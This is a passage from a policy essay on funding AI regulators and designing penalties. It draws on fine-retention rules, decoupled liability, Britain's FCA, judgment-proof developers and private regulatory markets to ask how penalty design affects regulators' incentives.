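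The agency's board oversees its budget and also decides the cases that its staff bring. The mayor in *Ward v. Village of Monroeville* had a similar combination of duties, but the privacy agency depends on fines much less than his village did. A 2020 ballot measure guarantees it at least $10 million a year from the state's general fund, and each fine for failing to register has been small. S&P Global, a financial information company, registered 313 days late and paid $200 a day, for a total of $62,600, or about 0.6% of the guaranteed $10 million.

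Registration fees bring in more than these fines. The fee was $6,600 in 2025, so 500 brokers would have paid $3.3 million, about as much as 53 fines the size of S&P Global's. Finding an unregistered broker can also bring in another fee every year. This gives the agency a modest financial reason to look for unregistered brokers, which the legislature wanted it to do anyway. The law limits the gain by tying the fee to the reasonable cost of running the registry and the deletion website.

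The agency has accepted at least one remedy that brought in no money. In 2025, Background Alert, a company that sold profiles of people, agreed to shut down until 2028 and to pay a $50,000 fine only if it broke the agreement. An agency that cared only about its fund would have asked for the fine and let the company stay in business. One settlement can't establish how the agency usually behaves, but it shows that a regulator that can keep penalties may still choose a different remedy.

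Potential fines grew in August 2026, when brokers had to start processing requests from the deletion website. A broker that ignores these requests can owe $200 per request per day. The maximum fine for ignoring 10,000 requests for 30 days would be $60 million, nearly a thousand times what S&P Global paid and six times the agency's guaranteed $10 million. The legislature would have to decide how much of that money the agency could spend.

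## Designing AI penalties that do not reward the regulator

What a company pays for breaking a rule doesn't have to equal what anyone receives for catching it. *Decoupling Liability* (Polinsky and Che, 1991) studies the effects of separating the two amounts in private lawsuits, where the winner normally receives what the loser pays. Some American states had already separated them for punitive damages, which are added to the victim's compensation to punish the defendant. In some Iowa cases, the plaintiff kept only 25% of the punitive damages and the rest went to a public fund.

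Suppose each accident at a factory injures one person. Victims' legal costs are spread evenly from $0 to $200,000, and a victim sues if the award would exceed those costs. The factory pays $100,000 to each victim who sues and spends $20,000 per lawsuit on its own lawyers. Half the victims sue, so an accident costs the factory $60,000 on average. Now suppose the court makes the factory pay $180,000 but gives the victim only $60,000. Only 30% of victims sue, but an accident still costs the factory $60,000 on average, so it takes as much care as before. The two sides' combined legal costs fall from an average of $35,000 per accident to $15,000.

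Polinsky and Che conclude that the defendant should pay as much as possible, and that the government should separately set the plaintiff's reward at whatever level leads to the right number of lawsuits. They compare this with Becker's argument that high fines save money on police.

Lawmakers shouldn't take "as much as possible" literally. Polinsky and Che accept that lower payments may be better if defendants dislike risk, and very high penalties can also discourage useful products. Fryer, in *The Economics of Regulating AI*, writes that companies he works with dropped hiring algorithms that chose more fairly than people did, because the legal risk wasn't worth it. Choi and Sanchirico (2002), in *Should Plaintiffs Win What Defendants Lose?*, reject Polinsky and Che's conclusion after accounting for how the stakes affect each side's spending on a case. A regulator faces a similar problem,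 because a company that could lose $100 million will spend heavily on lawyers even if the regulator gains nothing by winning.

### One fine under three rules

Suppose an AI regulator with a budget of $50 million a year spends $10 million on a case against a developer. It could seek a $100 million fine, a $200 million fine, or an order that requires the developer to repair its safeguards but imposes no fine. The table shows how each outcome would affect the regulator's budget.

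| What happens to a fine | $100 million fine | $200 million fine | Order to repair, no fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator keeps it | Gains $90 million | Gains $190 million | Loses $10 million |
| Regulator recovers its costs | Breaks even | Breaks even | Loses $10 million |
| All of it goes to the general fund | Loses $10 million | Loses $10 million | Loses $10 million |

If the regulator keeps the fine, one successful case leaves it with $140 million, nearly three times its normal budget. Choosing the order instead would leave it with $100 million less, even if the order did far more for safety.

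Letting a regulator recover only its costs from fines removes its reason to seek larger ones, but it still has a financial reason to prefer a fine to an order, because only a fine pays for the case. Britain's speed camera partnerships had a similar reason to prefer installing cameras to making junctions safer. A law could correct this by making the developer pay for the investigation whether the case ends in a fine or an order.

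If all penalty money goes to the general fund, the regulator has no financial reason to prefer one outcome over another. But each case uses a fifth of its budget, so it may avoid pursuing a rich company that would fight for years. This rule depends on a reliable budget more than the other two do.

### The treasury, victims or everybody

Fines that go to the general fund matter little to a large government. A $100 million fine would have been about 0.003% of federal receipts in 2017. Private lawsuits raise a different concern. *Decoupling as Transactions Tax* argues that when the state takes more from defendants than it gives to plaintiffs, it in effect taxes the transaction that led to the lawsuit. Customers of a risky but useful product could pay part of that tax.

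Paying the money to victims is a poor fit for AI safety rules because most of the penalties in the new AI laws are for failures, such as not publishing a safety plan, that may not have hurt anybody yet. Generous awards can also attract false claims. Polinsky and Che warn that people may invent injuries if the government adds money to what the defendant pays.

The government could instead divide each fine equally among the whole population. A $100 million fine would give each of about 340 million Americans 29 cents, which is too little to make anyone campaign for more fines. Sending the payments separately would cost more than they were worth, so the government would have to add them to something like a tax credit. In a state of 600,000 people, the same fine would give each person $167, and voters might start to like fines on companies based elsewhere. A rebate therefore works best where paying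 fines into the general fund is already fairly safe.

### Britain's 2012 change

Until 2012, Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA), which the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) replaced in 2013, used fines to reduce the annual fees that financial firms paid for supervision. Out-Law's *Financial services regulators can only keep money from fines to cover costs* reports that the Treasury decided to take everything above the regulator's enforcement costs. The Treasury backdated the change to April 2012 to include the penalties that Barclays had agreed to pay over attempts to manipulate LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate.

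The regulator can deduct what it spends on particular cases, but not general costs such as senior managers' pay, according to the official notes to the *Financial Services Act 2012* (2012). HM Treasury's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Payment to Treasury of Penalties (Enforcement Costs) Order* (2013) explains that the deduction is meant to protect firms that obey the rules from paying for cases against those that don't.

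Even the fine money the FCA keeps doesn't increase its budget. For 2026/27, the FCA (2026) needed £788.9 million and used £72.4 million of retained fines to cut firms' fees to £716.5 million. If it had collected no fines, firms would have paid £72.4 million more and the FCA would have had the same budget. This arrangement avoids the bias towards fines in the cost-recovery example, where the money goes into the regulator's own budget.

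The New Statesman (2013) objected that the government now profited from financial wrongdoing, and the growth in fines could look like proof. Fines totalled £66.1 million in 2011, according to Financial Planning Today's *Total cost of FSA fines in 2011 stands at £66m*, and £1.47 billion in 2014, about 22 times as much, according to the FCA's *2014 fines*.

But the regulator was imposing fewer fines. The number fell from 83 in 2010/11 to 46 in 2013/14, according to Financial Planning Today's *Total FCA fines in a year trebled to £1.5 billion*. The total rose because of very large penalties for rigging LIBOR and currency markets. According to Financial Reporter's *FCA issue review of fines after record-breaking year*, a tougher penalty policy for wrongdoing since 2010 was also taking effect. Both would probably have raised the total regardless of who received the money.

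Fines then fell sharply under the same rule, to a total of £22.2 million in 2016, according to the FCA's *2016 fines*. IBTimes UK's *Relief for City as amount of FCA fines falls to lowest level* reports that Andrew Bailey, who ran the FCA by then, said keeping fines at their old level would require "a major blowup every year" and that this was not the objective.

The government doesn't seem to have protected this source of income either. By December 10, 2014, the FCA had passed £1.37 billion of that year's fines to the Treasury, according to the FCA's *Freedom of Information*. Yet George Osborne, the finance minister, sacked the FCA's chief executive, Martin Wheatley, after London's financial industry objected to his confrontational style, according to Sharecast's *FCA fines tally falls to 15-year low*. If Osborne had cared mainly about income from fines, he would have had a good reason to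 keep Wheatley.

Britain's experience shows that a regulator can impose record fines without keeping them, but it is a limited test. The LIBOR cases came at the same time as the new rule, and there is no comparison group. The regulator also could not spend extra money from fines before 2012, so the British case can't show how an agency would react to losing fine income that it had been spending.

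### A regulator that nobody wants to fund

The main objection to taking fines away from a regulator is that legislators may then underfund it, or that the industry may capture it, meaning that the regulator starts to serve the companies it supervises. *Rebooting Administrative Enforcement for the Information Economy* (Cohen, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from Georgetown University, argues that underfunding is already common in the United States. Agency heads appointed by both parties tell Congress every year that they lack resources. Their staff feel pressure to settle cases and to avoid complicated ones.

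Critics of the FCA worry more about capture. The agency now has a legal duty to promote economic growth, and The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Fines for UK financial crime nosedive to ‘pitiful’ lows* (2026) quotes a Labour peer, Prem Sikka, who thinks this will tempt it to overlook misconduct. Low fines alone don't prove him right. In 2025/26 the FCA fined 7 firms, down from 16, but secured 17 criminal convictions, up from 5, according to Linklaters' *FCA releases latest stats on enforcement*. An agency that depended on fines for its funding might have been reluctant to accept fewer fines in return for more convictions.

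The objection is a strong argument for giving a regulator secure income, but fines are a poor way to provide it. The FCA's budget for its regular work in 2014/15 was £452 million. The fines it imposed in 2014 would have covered that budget more than three times over, while those it imposed in 2016 would have covered about 18 days of it. An agency that relied on fines would have had to dismiss most of its staff or find other conduct to punish. Fine income would not stop capture either, because a regulator that wants to please an industry can bring fewer cases.

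A levy on developers, like New York's, is more reliable. The legislature could approve the regulator's budget for several years at a time and set the levy to match, with a reserve for unusually expensive lawsuits. A multi-year budget would make it harder to punish the regulator for bringing an unpopular case, but it wouldn't force a timid regulator to act. Lemos and Minzner's argument for letting a sluggish agency keep some of the money it recovers is strongest when the regulator is timid, but a legislature should first check whether the agency has enough staff to bring cases.

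The levy also shouldn't fall when fines rise, at least in an industry with few companies. Suppose a levy on developers funds the AI regulator's $50 million budget, and the developer that owes the $100 million fine normally pays 40% of the levy. If the fine replaced the next year's levy, that developer would in effect recover $20 million of its fine. Its rivals would save $30 million, which would give them a reason to accuse it of more violations. In British financial regulation, thousands of fee payers share the savings from fines, so few of them have much to gain from any one case.

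### Choosing cases and setting penalties

Even a regulator with a secure budget may choose the wrong cases or seek large fines for publicity. A formula can limit the fines. Becker's rule divides the harm from a violation by the chance of catching it, so if a violation does $10 million of harm and the regulator catches one in five, the fine is $50 million. The regulator can't raise that figure to impress legislators without overstating the harm or understating the chance of detection. Both are hard to estimate when a developer has skipped a safety test but no accident has resulted, so a simpler schedule based on the type of violation and the size of the developer may work better in practice.

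A formula based on harm can also fail because of how companies respond. *Profitable Misconduct, Corporate Governance, and Law Enforcement* (Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer, 2025) models a company that designs its manager's pay to maximise profit after fines, and assumes that misconduct is still profitable because fines are too low or detection too rare. Basing fines on harm instead of illegal profit can then lead to more harm. Discounts for companies that report themselves can also backfire, because they make misconduct cheaper. These results come from a theoretical model and don't apply where penalties are high enough to make misconduct unprofitable.

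A separate judge or tribunal can reject a weak case or reduce an excessive fine, but it never sees the cases that a regulator decides not to bring, and it may not see settlements either. Courts often have to approve settlements in class actions, where one lawsuit covers many victims, and an AI law could require the same for large settlements with the regulator. The tribunal could then ask why the regulator had accepted money instead of a change to the product.

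If a developer can still prevent the harm, the regulator should usually order it to fix the problem before imposing a fine. The FCA's *Enforcement data* describes a similar approach, in which the FCA can quickly restrict what a firm may do and uses enforcement action mainly for past conduct. Putting the order first also stops a regulator from letting a daily penalty build up. But if every first violation leads only to an order, a developer can save money by ignoring the rules until somebody notices. Regulators should therefore fine concealment and repeated violations from the start.

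Judging the regulator by the harm it prevents would give its managers something better to report than fines. The FCA's *Annual report 2025/26* estimates that its work produced £5.6 billion in benefits, or £7.2 for each £1 it spent. This estimate is closer to what the public wants from a regulator than a total of penalties, but an agency that estimates its own benefits has a reason to overstate them. If the regulator were judged by the number of AI incidents, it could improve its record by discouraging developers from reporting them. An outside body could instead plant known faults in test systems and measure how many the regulator's auditors find.

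### Harm larger than the company

A fine after an accident deters poorly if the harm could be greater than everything the company owns. Suppose a developer has assets of $20 billion and runs a 1-in-1,000 risk each year of an accident that would do $500 billion of harm. The expected harm is $500 million a year, and a safeguard that costs $100 million a year would remove the risk. But the developer can't lose more than $20 billion, so even if it is certain to lose everything after an accident, its expected loss is only $20 million a year. It therefore saves money by leaving out the safeguard, and raising the maximum fine from $20 billion to $500 billion would not change that.

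The company may be able to reduce even the $20 billion. Admati and colleagues point out that bankruptcy can limit what a company pays for misconduct. They also cite research showing that companies already in debt have strong reasons to borrow more, which can leave less money to pay a later fine.

A penalty for leaving out the safeguard can work even when a penalty for the accident can't. If auditors have an 80% chance of noticing that the safeguard is missing, the expected cost of a $150 million fine is $120 million, which is more than the safeguard costs. The developer can also afford to pay the full $150 million.

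This only works if auditors keep checking, even in years when every developer obeys the rules and pays no fines. In the example, the safeguard saves society $400 million a year after its own cost, so audits could be worth nearly that much even if they raised no revenue. A regulator that funded its audits from fines would run short of money if the audits worked. Polinsky and Che reach a related result for lawsuits. When the harm is very large and the defendant can't pay more, the best reward for suing is higher than the defendant's payment, and the government has to supply the difference.

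Funding only part of the work may achieve little. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) models a company that responds to each penalty by redesigning its product so that the harm continues in a new form. If the regulator is slow to detect each new version, the company profits from it before the next penalty and keeps redesigning. Better monitoring stops this only once the regulator's investment passes a threshold. Below that threshold, the regulator may find more violations and do more work without reducing the total harm.

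In Jin and colleagues' model, the company can also use AI to make redesign cheaper, which raises the threshold. If AI tools flag suspicious conduct for human review, false alarms can use up the reviewers' time. A legislature that gave an AI regulator half the auditors it needed might therefore get much less than half the benefit. The model doesn't estimate how many auditors an actual regulator would need.

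### Competing enforcers and public explanations

Cohen and colleagues want to change the incentives of American enforcers directly. They would give several federal agencies and state attorneys general overlapping authority over the same technology companies, so that a company that captured one agency would still face the others. The agencies would share evidence and consult one another to avoid duplicating cases.

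Competition between enforcers protects well against an agency that does nothing, but it could also make them pursue money more aggressively. Cohen and colleagues praise Texas and Illinois for gaining national attention through their facial recognition laws, and Texas used its law to win the record payment from Meta. Lemos and Minzner warned that enforcers that keep what they win may also undercut one another in settlements. Overlapping authority would therefore be safer if the money from all the enforcers' cases went somewhere none of them controlled.

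Regulators may also avoid ordering changes to software, and prefer fines, for a reason unrelated to budgets: they don't know enough about software design. Cohen and colleagues address this with a proposal modelled on product recalls, which would give agencies clear authority to order a redesign. The company would propose its own repair, and the agency could reject it and, if no acceptable plan followed, take the product off the market. A new Digital Redesign Bureau would supply experts to the agencies but could not bring cases itself.

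They would also increase the visibility of some agency decisions not to act. For example, if an agency found an arguable violation after a publicly known investigation but brought no charges, it would have to explain why. A separate Office of Enforcement Accountability would read case files and report to Congress on patterns of too much or too little enforcement. It couldn't intervene in a current case, but after serious or repeated under-enforcement it could refer the matter to a state attorney general. The office could therefore review neglected cases that never come before a judge. But it would also depend on Congress for money, and a Congress that wanted weak enforcement could underfund both the office and the agencies.

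Cohen and colleagues propose that the worst violations and repeat offenders face minimum penalties that an agency couldn't bargain away. These could include temporary bans on offering a service, which bring in no revenue. A minimum fine would be riskier if the regulator kept it, because it would guarantee the regulator income from every case that qualified for it.

Cohen and colleagues would also hold executives personally responsible. Admati and colleagues show how a company can offset the deterrent effect of a fine on a manager. Suppose misconduct earns a company $100 million and the manager's shares give her 1% of that. An expected personal fine of $1.5 million outweighs her $1 million gain. If the company raises her stake to 2%, she gains $2 million and the fine no longer deters her. Cohen and colleagues also suggest banning people from a role or an industry, which a company would probably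 find harder to compensate for.

### Private regulators

In a regulatory market, the government sets safety targets and licenses private regulators, and each AI company has to hire one of these regulators to show that it meets the targets. Competition might lead the regulators to develop better tests than a government would. But companies choose and pay their regulators, so the regulators have the same reason to be lenient as the auditors in the FRONTIER Act.

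The government could add its own payments to reward regulators for being strict. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) compares two ways of doing this in a model where AI companies see how good their regulator is before deciding how safely to behave. The first is a bounty for each unsafe company the regulator catches. The second pays the regulator every year unless the government finds that it missed unsafe behaviour it should have detected.

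The bounty defeats its own purpose. Suppose good testing costs a regulator $1 million more per company, and the bounty is $5 million. Companies that face a good regulator behave safely, so the regulator catches nobody, earns no bounty and loses the $1 million. A regulator that does no testing also catches nobody, but it saves the $1 million. Good regulators therefore have no reason to keep testing well, and the companies go back to taking risks. Polinsky had pointed out much the same problem with enforcers paid for each detection.

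Suppose the government instead pays the regulator $2 million a year per company and withholds the payment if it discovers that the regulator missed a violation. The good regulator earns $1 million after its extra costs, while the bad one earns nothing if the government discovers every miss. But if the government discovers only a quarter of them, the bad regulator earns $1.5 million on average, more than the good one. At that rate of discovery, good testing is more profitable only if the payment exceeds $4 million.

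Bova and colleagues recommend the second kind of payment but warn against making it too generous, because that could slow down companies whose products carry little risk. They also say it requires a government that can monitor AI companies well itself. A government that dismissed its own technical staff after licensing private regulators would discover fewer of the regulators' mistakes, and would then have to pay them more to do the job properly.
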